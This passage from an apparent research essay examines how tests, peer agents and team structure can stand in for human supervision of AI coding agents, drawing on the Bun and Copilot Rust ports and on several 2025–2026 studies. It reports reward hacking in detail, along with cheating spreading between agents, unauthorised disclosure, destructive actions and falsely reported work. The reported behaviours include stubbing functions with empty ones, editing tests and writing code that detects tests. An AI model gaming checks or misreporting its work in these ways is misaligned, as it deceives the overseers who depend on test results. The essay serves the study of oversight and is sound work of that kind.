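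Sumner could instead have given the team a strict style guide, but people would have had to enforce it by reviewing one another's code. "Compiler errors are a better feedback loop than a style guide," he wrote. In Kerr and Jermier's terms, he chose task-provided feedback over formalization.

In May 2026 agents running on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days.

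| Stage | What the agents did | What checked the work | What Sumner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Wrote a guide to turning Zig into Rust, and a list of how long each piece of data must stay in memory | Reviewing agents | Discussed the guide with Claude for three hours and read both documents |
| Trial | Translated 3 files | Two reviewing agents per file | Chose to start small |
| Translation | Translated all 1,448 files | Two reviewing agents per file | Changed the instructions when agents disrupted each other's work |
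| Compiling | Fixed about 16,000 errors | The compiler and reviewing agents | Told reviewers to reject workarounds that needed long explanations |
| Testing | Fixed the code behind each failing test | Bun's existing tests and reviewing agents | Confirmed that the tests were really running |
| Merging | None | The full set of tests on six platforms | Tried some commands by hand and accepted the code |

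Up to 64 agents worked at once. For a typical fix, one agent changed the code, two looked for faults in the change, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code without its author's reasoning and had instructions to assume it was wrong. They caught some serious bugs that the compiler had accepted. In one, the new code passed memory to another library to close later, then freed it immediately.

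The reviewers were also Claude, so they may have shared some of the blind spots of the agents that wrote the code, as Seymour shared Claudius's in Anthropic's shop. The tests were more independent. People had already been using them on the old version, and because they were written in TypeScript, they could run on the Rust version unchanged. On one version of Linux, they made 1,386,826 checks. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. By 14 May every test passed on all six platforms, and the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.

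### The engineer's part

Sumner spent most of the port's 11 days reading the agents' output, and when he found a problem, he usually changed their instructions instead of repairing the code.

When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, some of them replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones, which compile without errors. The agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem went away within hours. The tests would probably have exposed many of the empty functions later, but only those that a test relied on.

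The tests and the compiler replaced most human checking. They also replaced some human direction, because each failure became an agent's next task. Sumner still decided when to accept the result and chose the overall approach, which was to translate everything at once and stay as close to the old code as possible.

It's harder to say whether the tests strictly substituted for Sumner's supervision, since nobody ran the port without him. They may also have been an enhancer. The finished port added 1,009,272 lines in 11 days, or about 64 lines a minute around the clock, which is more than anyone could read carefully. Test results showed Sumner where things were going wrong, which probably made each hour of his attention more effective.

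### Faults that passed every test

After the merge, people found 19 regressions (things that had worked in the old version but no longer did). The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

One fault involved a check that programmers use during development. Zig always runs the code inside the check, but the Rust compiler removes the equivalent check, including the code inside it, from the version that users receive. The check contained a step that the program needed, so a feature that updates a web page while a programmer edits it worked in the development version but sometimes broke for users.

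In another bug, an agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment saying the number was temporary, and no one replaced it. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Presumably no test stored enough names to reach it. A person who read the source file might well have noticed the comment.

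The other examples Sumner gives are a crash on text with an odd number of bytes and a stray letter "r" after package names.

The nineteen faults, a small number for a million lines, are only those found by July. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so he has an interest in presenting the port as a success. His estimate that three engineers would have needed a year is an informed guess. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

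Some outside evidence suggests that the new version works. Anthropic has shipped it inside Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy on his own computer. A serious fault in such a widely used product would be hard to hide. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, and the Rust version uses far less memory on some tasks.

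### GitHub's port and rebuilt games

GitHub moved more slowly when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. Agents wrote most of the new version, more than 800,000 lines of Rust, in about 14.5 weeks. Stephen Toub, who drove the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. By his own accounting, it cost about $120,000 in AI use and took three weeks of his time.

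According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), Sumner replaced everything at once, while GitHub replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way, more than one a day. If something broke, the GitHub team could look first at the component it had just replaced, and users were testing the new code long before the port was complete.

GitHub also kept human review. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, batches of changes that a team can review before accepting. The average batch would have contained over 6,000 lines of the finished code. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) credits Toub's teammates with reviewing the work but points out that no human read all of it. Toub alone would have had to read more than 100 lines a minute, and do nothing else, to finish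 in three working weeks (about 120 hours). Human review must have been selective, and tests had to cover much of the rest.

Hobbyists who rebuild video games can use a stricter check. They have the finished game but not its source code, so they try to write source code that compiles into the same program. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this work suits AI agents because a computer can compare the result with the original. If the two programs match byte for byte, they will behave identically on the same machine, even in situations that nobody thought to test.

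Even a perfect match doesn't show that people can read and change the source code, which is the point of rebuilding a game. An agent could paste in the original machine code as a block of data, which would match exactly but be useless.

Developers can't require an identical program in most rewrites, but in some they can compare intermediate results. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used agents to move part of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The developer required the new code to translate JavaScript into byte-for-byte the same instructions as the old code. The port came to about 25,000 lines in two weeks, with no regressions. This is the cleanest result of the three ports, but the port was also the smallest and most closely supervised. The developer chose what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, so the strict comparison can't fully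 explain the result.

### Why tests suit rewrites

A rewrite has an unusual advantage because a correct version of the program already exists. If it is unclear what the new program should do, an agent can check what the old one does. New products are harder because nobody can test whether a button is in the right place until somebody has decided where it belongs. *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, from sysdesign-wiki, also lists a well-specified target as the first precondition. It describes how one engineer used agents to reproduce 94% of the interface of Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, in about a week.

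Checks in these projects also take little enough effort to repeat after every change, so they can expose an agent's wrong assumption before much has been built on it. A human reviewer could not realistically reread a million lines each time something changed.

Errors are also easy to locate. A compiler lists the file and line of each one, so Sumner's workflow could divide 16,000 errors among 64 agents, or about 250 each. But if a shop's profits fall in a week when the agent changed forty prices, the total doesn't show which price was wrong.

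However, the old program is an imperfect guide. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour, such as undocumented quirks that users rely on. Copying can also preserve mistakes. Bun's agents reproduced an old error in the code that stored file names, and the placeholder then made the error much easier to trigger.

Checking the code may now be the harder part of such projects. Anthropic rewrote the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, replacing Python with Rust. Smith (2026), discussing the rewrite in *Anthropic's Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, concluded that generating code is becoming easier than proving it works.

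### Rewarding tests while hoping for good software

In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), published three years before he and Jermier published the theory of substitutes, Steven Kerr argued that organisations often reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research. One cause, in Kerr's view, is a fascination with objective criteria. It's easier to count a professor's publications than to judge their lectures.

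Tests are objective and easy to count, so they carry the same risk. With agents, the risk is reward hacking, which here means passing the tests in a way that defeats their purpose. The empty functions in the Bun port are a mild example.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents do this. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For instance, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. An agent that follows the instructions fails the test, so any agent that passes has cheated. The researchers told the agents to prioritise the instructions over the tests and not to modify the tests.

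The study used 103 short programming puzzles and 349 tasks from real software projects, each in two versions. One version changed a single expected answer, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. On the real projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks with a changed answer and 54% of tasks with a contradictory test. On the puzzles, it cheated on only 2.9% of tasks with a changed answer.

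Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned a special answer, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. One GPT-5 solution created a value that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests both passed.

The researchers then changed the conditions. The table uses the version with contradictory tests.

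| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, real projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call for a person, real projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person, real projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several attempts with feedback, real projects | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

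The last row gives a reason to doubt that feedback can replace a supervisor. Letting agents retry after a failure raised their success on solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the impossible ones, possibly because agents cheat when they run out of honest approaches.

Written rules worked very well on the puzzles but much less well on real projects. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still cheat in other ways. The option to stop was very effective for OpenAI's models but much less so for Claude Opus 4.1. It brings a person back into the process, so it makes human oversight easier to use rather than replacing it.

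A second model can look for cheating, but it misses many cases. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the puzzles, but on real projects Opus 4 caught 57% to 65% and Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50%. In one case that Opus 4 missed, an agent defended a wrong answer as necessary for "backward compatibility". Sumner's rule against long justifications seems a sensible response to such excuses.

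These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where most tests are correct. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 tasks have a faulty test and an agent cheats on 54% of those 20. It would cheat on about 11 tasks, and a monitor that catches 60% of cases would miss about four. Agents may also cheat on tasks they could have solved honestly. The researchers read some of the solutions that the monitor had flagged on ordinary tasks, and most did involve cheating.

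The models in the experiment are from 2025, and current models are much stronger. Newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, but across all the models tested, more capable ones generally cheated more. More recent cases suggest that the problem persists. The Bun port contained empty functions, and some of the research agents that Wen and colleagues studied in 2026 worked out test answers from changes in their score. Neither case gives a rate to compare with those from 2025.

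### A test suite that covers 90% of the work

Honest agents can also produce faulty software that passes every test. Suppose a program has 1,000 required behaviours and the tests check 900 of them. An agent works until all 900 pass. The table shows three programs it might produce.

| Untested behaviours that work | Test result | Remaining faults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 pass | 0 |
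| 80 of 100 | 900 of 900 pass | 20 |
| 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 pass | 100 |

The test results are the same for all three. A final pass rate of 100% doesn't show that the untested part is good, because the agent reached it by repairing the failures that the tests found. If its first draft got 80% of everything right, 180 of the 900 tested behaviours and 20 of the 100 untested ones were broken. The agent could use the test results to find and fix the 180, but not the 20. The first draft's pass rate is therefore a better guide to the untested part than the final 100%.

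A team can get a similar estimate by hiding some of the tests from the agent until the end. If it hides 90 of the 900 tests and the program passes 72 of those 90, about 80% of the untested behaviours probably work too. This assumes that the hidden tests resemble the untested behaviours, which may be optimistic, since people tend to write tests for situations they have thought of.

If 20 of a program's 1,000 behaviours are faulty, someone who uses 20 behaviours chosen at random has about a one in three chance of meeting at least one fault (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Some faults also matter more than others. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that when developers rewrote Ubuntu's basic commands in Rust, an audit found 113 issues, none of them the memory errors that Rust prevents. One flaw let the command that deletes files bypass the safeguard against deleting the entire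 system. Botmonster Tech doesn't present this as an AI rewrite, and human programmers can make such mistakes. A compiler can't catch them because the code is valid but does the wrong thing.

Bun's team has since looked for faults that its tests don't cover by running software that continually feeds varied input to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which Claude writes and people review. The method is good at finding crashes but much less useful for finding plausible wrong answers, unless there is something to compare them with.

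### When tests can replace a person's checking

Automated tests can replace most of a person's checking when they don't come from the agent being checked. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the tests, but it needs a way to report a test that seems wrong, because otherwise it has to either fail that test or cheat to pass it.

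The tests must cover the most harmful failures. Where they don't, mistakes need to be easy to reverse. Bun's team could remove a stray letter from package names in the next release, but a later release can't restore a customer's deleted files. Someone also has to confirm that the tests are running, because an absence of failures could mean that they never ran.

Even under these conditions, a person has to choose the tests, which means deciding what the software is for. Tests that check only a program's answers will pass a version that takes twice as long to produce them. A person also has to decide which of the old program's quirks are worth keeping and how much evidence is enough. When every test had passed, Sumner was confident enough to commit to the Rust version, but not yet to release it.

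## How AI agents respond to the conduct of other agents

Kerr and Jermier expected close-knit work groups to do some of a supervisor's job. Colleagues who depend on one another can explain the work to a newcomer, spot mistakes early and show disapproval when someone cuts corners. If AI agents did the same, a company could rely on them to catch some of the cheating that automated tests miss.

### Cohesion and norms in human groups

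A close-knit group holds its members to its norms, whether those norms are good or bad. Stanley Seashore's 1954 study of 228 groups in a machinery factory found that members of a cohesive group produced similar amounts, but some cohesive groups settled on high output and others on low output.

In *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993), James Barker described a small electronics manufacturer that had replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams. The members agreed on values such as delivering on time, turned them into rules about matters like punctuality, and enforced the rules on one another. They policed one another more strictly than their managers had. The evidence comes from one company, but it covers discipline, which the studies of the confectionery plant left out.

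It is usually hard to tell how much people influence one another, because they choose their friends. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) points out that rule-breakers may simply seek out other rule-breakers. Researchers can avoid this problem with AI agents by assigning the agents to teams at random.

### Seeing a teammate cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of this kind and consists of 17 experiments on six commercial models, with plans and predictions filed in advance. It covers 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in.

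Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass the faulty test only by cheating. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified.

Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct work.

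GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model behind about 80% of the agents, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Teammates caused at most part of that increase. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Live teammates also wrote the record in this experiment, so teams with easily gamed problems would have had more cheats in their records.

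A later experiment dealt with both difficulties by planting the cheats and keeping everything else the same. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example therefore had a large effect on all three, though 94% is near the top of the range. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. OpenAI made the other five commercial models, so the study provides little evidence about how other developers' models behave.

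The ranking of models is also unlikely to be stable. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Hu and colleagues also found that agents built on small, freely available models could pass the habit to stronger commercial ones. The weakest member of a mixed team may therefore have a large influence on how the others behave.

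### Rejection, warnings and memory

Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels and found that they often copied it even when the record showed it had been caught. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. Most agents also copied the cheat when it was simply labelled as rejected.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record (34%) also cheated. The rejected code stayed visible, which gave other agents a method. Removing it from the record might help, though Vaid leaves that for future research.

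Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning others early. When the record carried no labels, a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. Once the cheat had been accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A warning placed in the record above an honest agent's code, rather than in chat, made almost no difference.

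When agents saw that six teammates had worked honestly, without explanation, and failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, while none of the agents that saw an empty record did. Unexplained honesty may only teach other agents that honest work fails.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from the honest agents kept cheating to 12%.

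However, all of this cheating happened on one of the two problems that the networks worked on. None of the 3,055 agents working on the other problem cheated. The results show that one cheat can spread a long way, but they don't establish how often that will happen.

Cheating could also carry over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% versus 32%.

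This suggests that the habit depends mainly on the text an agent has in front of it. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) similarly reports that agents with a history of colluding accepted 50 of 60 verdicts without seeing the log behind them, while agents with their memory wiped accepted 5 of 60. A company can start a fresh agent for each task, which it can't do with an employee who has picked up bad habits, but the fresh agent also lacks anything useful the previous one learned.

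It is less clear how much misconduct spreads this way in practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The same self-selection problem complicates research on human friends.

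### Good and bad influences in Workerville

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of misconduct than cheating on a faulty test, with 210 simulated workplace tasks in areas such as finance, health support and software. The researchers ran each task under 16 sets of conditions on six models, for 20,160 runs in all.

The conditions varied three influences on the agent, each of which could be good, neutral or bad. The first was the principal, the person the agent works for. A good principal insisted on proper approval, while a bad one pressed the agent to act before getting it or to disclose restricted material. The agent's peers could warn against unsafe requests or praise shortcuts as efficient. Its memory could record the benefits of caution or a history of resentment and acting first.

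AI judges, guided by examples that people had reviewed, decided whether each run involved unauthorised disclosure, a destructive or unauthorised action, or poor or falsely reported work. The table shows how many percentage points the rate rose when one influence changed from good to bad and the other two stayed neutral.

| Influence | Unauthorised disclosure | Destructive or unauthorised action | Poor or false work | Any of these |
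|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 46.8 | 45.9 | 34.7 | 42.7 |
| Peers | 21.4 | 47.5 | 34.1 | 39.8 |
| Memory | 36.8 | 36.6 | 33.4 | 33.5 |

Overall, peers had nearly as much effect as the principal, and in the same direction in all six models. They had less effect on disclosure.

Bad peers raised the rate of unsafe runs by more percentage points than good peers lowered it. With all three influences neutral, 26.7% of runs were unsafe. Good peers lowered the rate by 12.4 points for Qwen 3.5 and 11.4 points for DeepSeek V3.2. If the average fall across the six models was about 12 points, bad peers must have raised the rate by about 28 points to produce the total difference of 39.8 points between good and bad peers. Proportionally, the effects would be similar, with good peers roughly halving the rate and bad peers roughly doubling it.

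The imbalance is much clearer when peers and the principal conflict. Adding bad peers to a good principal raised the unsafe rate by 38.9 points, with increases in all six models, while adding good peers to a bad principal lowered it by only 5.8 points, with decreases in three of the six.

Good peers look more like a supplement than a substitute in Kerr and Jermier's sense. A substitute would make the principal's conduct matter less, and the results give no sign of this. With neutral peers, a bad principal raised the average unsafe rate from 26.7% to 57.5%, or by about 31 points. With good peers, a bad principal raised the rate from 12.9% to 49.3% for Qwen 3.5 and from 14.3% to 51.4% for DeepSeek V3.2, or by about 36 and 37 points respectively. The comparison is rough because the neutral-peer figures average six models, while the good-peer figures are for single models.

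Some of the combined results are hard to explain. When an agent had a bad memory, adding both a good principal and good peers raised the unsafe rate by 14.5 points. Three bad influences also did less harm than two. On disclosure, for example, the rate was 16.5% with no bad influence, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with three. Luo and colleagues suggest that extra bad cues may become redundant or conflict, but they didn't test this.

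The researchers ran each model only once on each task and condition, although averaging over 210 tasks makes up for some of that. It's also difficult to make a good influence as strong as a bad one. A bad principal orders the agent to disclose a file, while a good peer only offers advice, so it may not be surprising that the agent usually follows the order.

### Honest teammates

Ozer and colleagues ran an experiment with 420 teams. In each team, three agents running on the same model worked on different tasks, each with a faulty test. A scripted fourth member then announced that it had cheated, announced that it had left the test failing and explained why, or stayed silent. The two announcements were similar in length and came from the same teammate, which makes this a fairer test of how much honest peers influence other agents.

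Across seven models, 62.9% of agents cheated with a silent teammate, 66.2% with a cheating one and 55.7% with an honest one. The honest teammate had a larger effect than the cheating one, although cheating also had more room to fall than to rise.

Cheating rates varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78.3% of the time with a silent teammate, 98.3% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, and an honest teammate could not influence it because it submitted its work as soon as the tests passed, without reading its teammate's message. In most cases it had written the cheat before its teammate sent the message.

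These effects are far smaller than Vaid's, probably for several reasons. The teammate described its conduct but showed no code, and the cheat wasn't labelled as approved. The instructions banned changes to the test file but didn't explicitly forbid writing code to suit one test, which may be why so many agents cheated from the start. The benefit of honesty didn't appear in a smaller set of 60 teams that mixed models from different developers.

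Cooperative peers had a stronger effect in an economic game where agents chose how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) found that a Qwen model that never cooperated on its own always cooperated in a group with four cooperative models and an elected manager. Even without a manager to enforce cooperation, a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent maintained 99.5% cooperation over 20 rounds. Groups with more defectors cooperated less reliably without a manager.

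### Reports and punishment

Human groups also correct their members by reporting and punishing them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. Half the agents were badly behaved, because of either their training or instructions to win at all costs.

The reporting system worked badly when any report led to immediate removal. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, agents with harmful training filed false reports against competitors, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones.

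The most dependable system had another model check reports, and gave less weight to agents with a record of false ones. It scored each agent's reliability as:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of valid reports, f is the number of false ones, and k sets how heavily false reports count. Every agent starts at 2/3. If k is 3, an agent with three valid reports and no false ones scores 5/6, or about 0.83. With three false reports as well, it scores 5/24, or about 0.21, because each false report is weighted more heavily than the last. This system came first or second of five in 11 of 12 settings.

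Peers did part of the checking here but had no authority to stop anyone. A verifier outside the group decided which reports were true, and software removed the bad agents. Those agents didn't improve, since the system worked by getting rid of them.

Milder punishment may do little. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) ran a simulated town of Grok agents and found that sanctions didn't change the behaviour of the agents that received them. In one of their studies, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time, and criminals took revenge on agents that had reported them. There were no crimes when software blocked them before they took effect. But a single agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in that study, so it is largely a test of that one agent. The researchers also designed the blocking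 system.

News of another agent's punishment can be more effective. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports an experiment in which twelve models chose suppliers under a weakly enforced environmental rule. When the models learned that another company had been fined, compliance rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit clearly lowered compliance in only two models. This looks like a rare case of good influence outweighing bad, though the models may have been responding to the risk of a fine rather than to what their peers thought was right.

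### Following a norm or copying an example

An agent that cheats after a teammate does may have concluded that the team allows cheating, or it may just have found code that works. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito et al., 2026) draws a similar distinction between conforming to fit in and conforming because others seem to know the answer. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but a company should fix its labels if agents respond to approval and hide the bad code if they copy methods.

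Vaid's labels help separate the two explanations because they change the approval and keep the example the same. Approval clearly mattered, and the sentence about acceptance produced cheating even when there was no example to copy. But most agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that a working method is often enough. In one experiment, an unattributed working cheat raised cheating by single agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no further difference. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

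Another approach is to surround an agent with others who share a habit unrelated to the rules. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated communities with arbitrary hidden rules, such as which door to use, and publicly marked anyone who broke them. GPT-5.6 Sol had learned eight of these rules perfectly. When the researchers gave everyone else in the community such a habit, it still behaved perfectly under six of the eight rules and never mistook the habit for a rule, which simple imitation can't explain.

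Agents were poor at learning rules by watching other agents. The best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without breaking a hidden rule 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 44% of the time, and 90.7% of the time when the researchers told it the rule. Agents learned rules most from their own punishments, less from other agents' punishments, and almost not at all from seeing others follow them. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol watched 173 moves that contradicted its mistaken idea of the rule, but revised that idea only after it was penalised itself.

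One example persuaded most of Vaid's agents while 173 failed here, possibly because agents learn readily from peers who show them how to finish a task but pay less attention to what peers reveal about the limits on it. The honest teammate in Ozer and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, because it showed a legitimate way to finish. If this explanation is right, shortcuts will spread more easily than restraint, and important limits should be in writing.

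Written limits can work well between agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents obeyed an instruction to send requests only through an administrator, but other agents saw the requests in a shared channel and acted on them anyway. They stopped doing this, with no drop in task success, when each agent was told to edit only what its own task required.

Another test of whether agents hold a norm is whether they enforce it on one another, as Barker's workers did. Among Ozer and colleagues' agents, only two of the 420 with a cheating teammate told it to admit to the cheating, and both ran on Claude Opus 5.5. The Claude models mentioned the cheating to the user in 87% to 97% of their final reports, but no other model did so in more than 20%. Such reports are useful only if someone with the authority to act on them reads them.

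## Experiments with the structure of AI agent teams

Agents seldom correct one another unprompted, but a company can make correction a separate job. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, described running hundreds of agents on a single software project. Willison (2026) explains that planning agents created tasks, working agents carried them out, and a judging agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents wrote over a million lines of code. With that much code, it matters a good deal whether dividing the work this way also gets it checked.

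### Seven forms of organisation

Canhui Liu's *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) compared seven ways of organising agents on 8,000 simulated tasks. Each task was a set of ratings, such as how easily it splits into parts and how easily someone can verify the result. A program calculated how well each way of organising agents would work for those ratings, without any AI model doing the tasks.

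The calculation depends heavily on what Liu calls contextual transaction cost, which is the cost of keeping information about a task usable as it passes between agents. For each event in a run, the cost is a weighted sum:

cost = w₁T + w₂H + w₃C + w₄D + w₅V + w₆G

T is the text and time used, H is the number of handoffs between agents, C is the information lost in summaries, D is drift in meaning, V is the effort of checking, and G is governance overhead. Suppose a planning agent reads a 40-page contract and sends a half-page brief to an agent that drafts legal advice. If the brief omits an important clause, the draft will probably omit it too, and a reviewer can discover this only by rereading the contract. A single agent that reads the whole contract avoids these problems.

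*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) measured a loss of this kind in real agents. Planners read a task's full requirements and passed instructions to a second agent that couldn't see those requirements. The planners' messages contained 79% of the critical terms on average, but only 24% appeared in what the second agent then typed or read. Agents can follow an instruction without repeating its words, so the true loss is probably smaller.

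Liu's main outcome is collective efficiency, defined as quality times the chance of success, divided by one plus a weighted cost. The table gives the averages.

| Form | How it works | Quality | Success | Cost | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive meta-organisation | A coordinator changes the structure to suit the task | 57.8 | 64% | 5.3 | 24.2 |
| Blackboard memory | Agents read and write a shared record | 55.6 | 59% | 7.5 | 20.4 |
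| Market contract | Agents take on parts of the task under structured contracts | 47.2 | 46% | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| Single expert | One agent does everything | 43.8 | 39% | 4.0 | 12.8 |
| Pipeline | Each agent does one step and passes the work on | 37.7 | 34% | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Hierarchy | A manager divides up the work and combines the results | 32.4 | 28% | 21.4 | 4.9 |
| Committee | Agents debate in free text | 1.7 | 15% | 70.8 | 0.1 |

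The pipeline, hierarchy and committee, which Liu calls human-imitation forms, all did worse than a single agent. The adaptive form was the most efficient on 69% of tasks and the blackboard on 25%.

These results mostly reflect Liu's assumptions. The committee's quality score, for example, is about a twenty-fifth of the single expert's, and it's hard to believe that real agents would lose nearly all their ability by talking to one another. The adaptive form also has a built-in advantage because it is given each task's ratings and can adjust to them. When Liu trained a program to choose among the other six forms for each task, it scored 20.33, barely better than using the blackboard every time (20.31). The adaptive form's lead therefore seems to come less from picking the right structure than from the other abilities Liu gave it, such as adjusting how much checking to do.

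Liu also recorded real models doing software repair, legal review and literature synthesis, and answering questions about long documents. These runs covered four of the seven forms.

| Form | Quality, commercial models | Successes | Efficiency | Quality, open models | Successes | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 92.0 | 12 of 12 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 4 of 8 | 41.0 |
| Pipeline | 89.0 | 10 of 12 | 39.9 | 76.2 | 5 of 8 | 29.1 |
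| Blackboard | 94.1 | 12 of 12 | 45.1 | 72.5 | 5 of 8 | 26.4 |
| Adaptive | 92.6 | 12 of 12 | 53.6 | 75.9 | 5 of 8 | 32.4 |

The single agent was now the most efficient form by a wide margin. Liu's explanation is that coordination isn't worth the overhead when a task is small and well within a model's ability. This is reasonable, since the commercial models already had twelve successes out of twelve. But the real runs don't confirm the simulation's ranking, and there are too few of them to establish much. Among the open models, the apparent benefit of teamwork is one extra success in eight.

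### How far the comparison with human organisations goes

Liu argues that agent teams are a "partial organizational analogue". Like firms, they divide work, coordinate the parts, develop routines, pass knowledge across boundaries and produce joint results. But firms also rely partly on motivation, trust and identity, while an agent team depends on its prompts, memory, permissions and validators (programs that check outputs). A reviewing agent, for example, reviews because its prompt assigns it that role and the software sends it the work.

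If this is right, giving agents a human organisation chart copies the handoffs but not what made them worthwhile. A committee of agents, for instance, spends effort on debate but can't give a decision legitimacy as a human committee can. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar argument to conclude that people have to write down the reasons behind agents' instructions in advance, because agents lack the background that employees pick up from colleagues and training.

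Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, are more hopeful about borrowing organisational principles from firms. Firms have long had to weigh the benefits of specialisation against the effort of coordination, and designers of agent teams face the same choice. A team can give each agent a few tools, so that no single agent has to understand hundreds. But coordination gets harder as the team grows, because five agents can form 10 pairs that might need to communicate, and ten agents can form 45.

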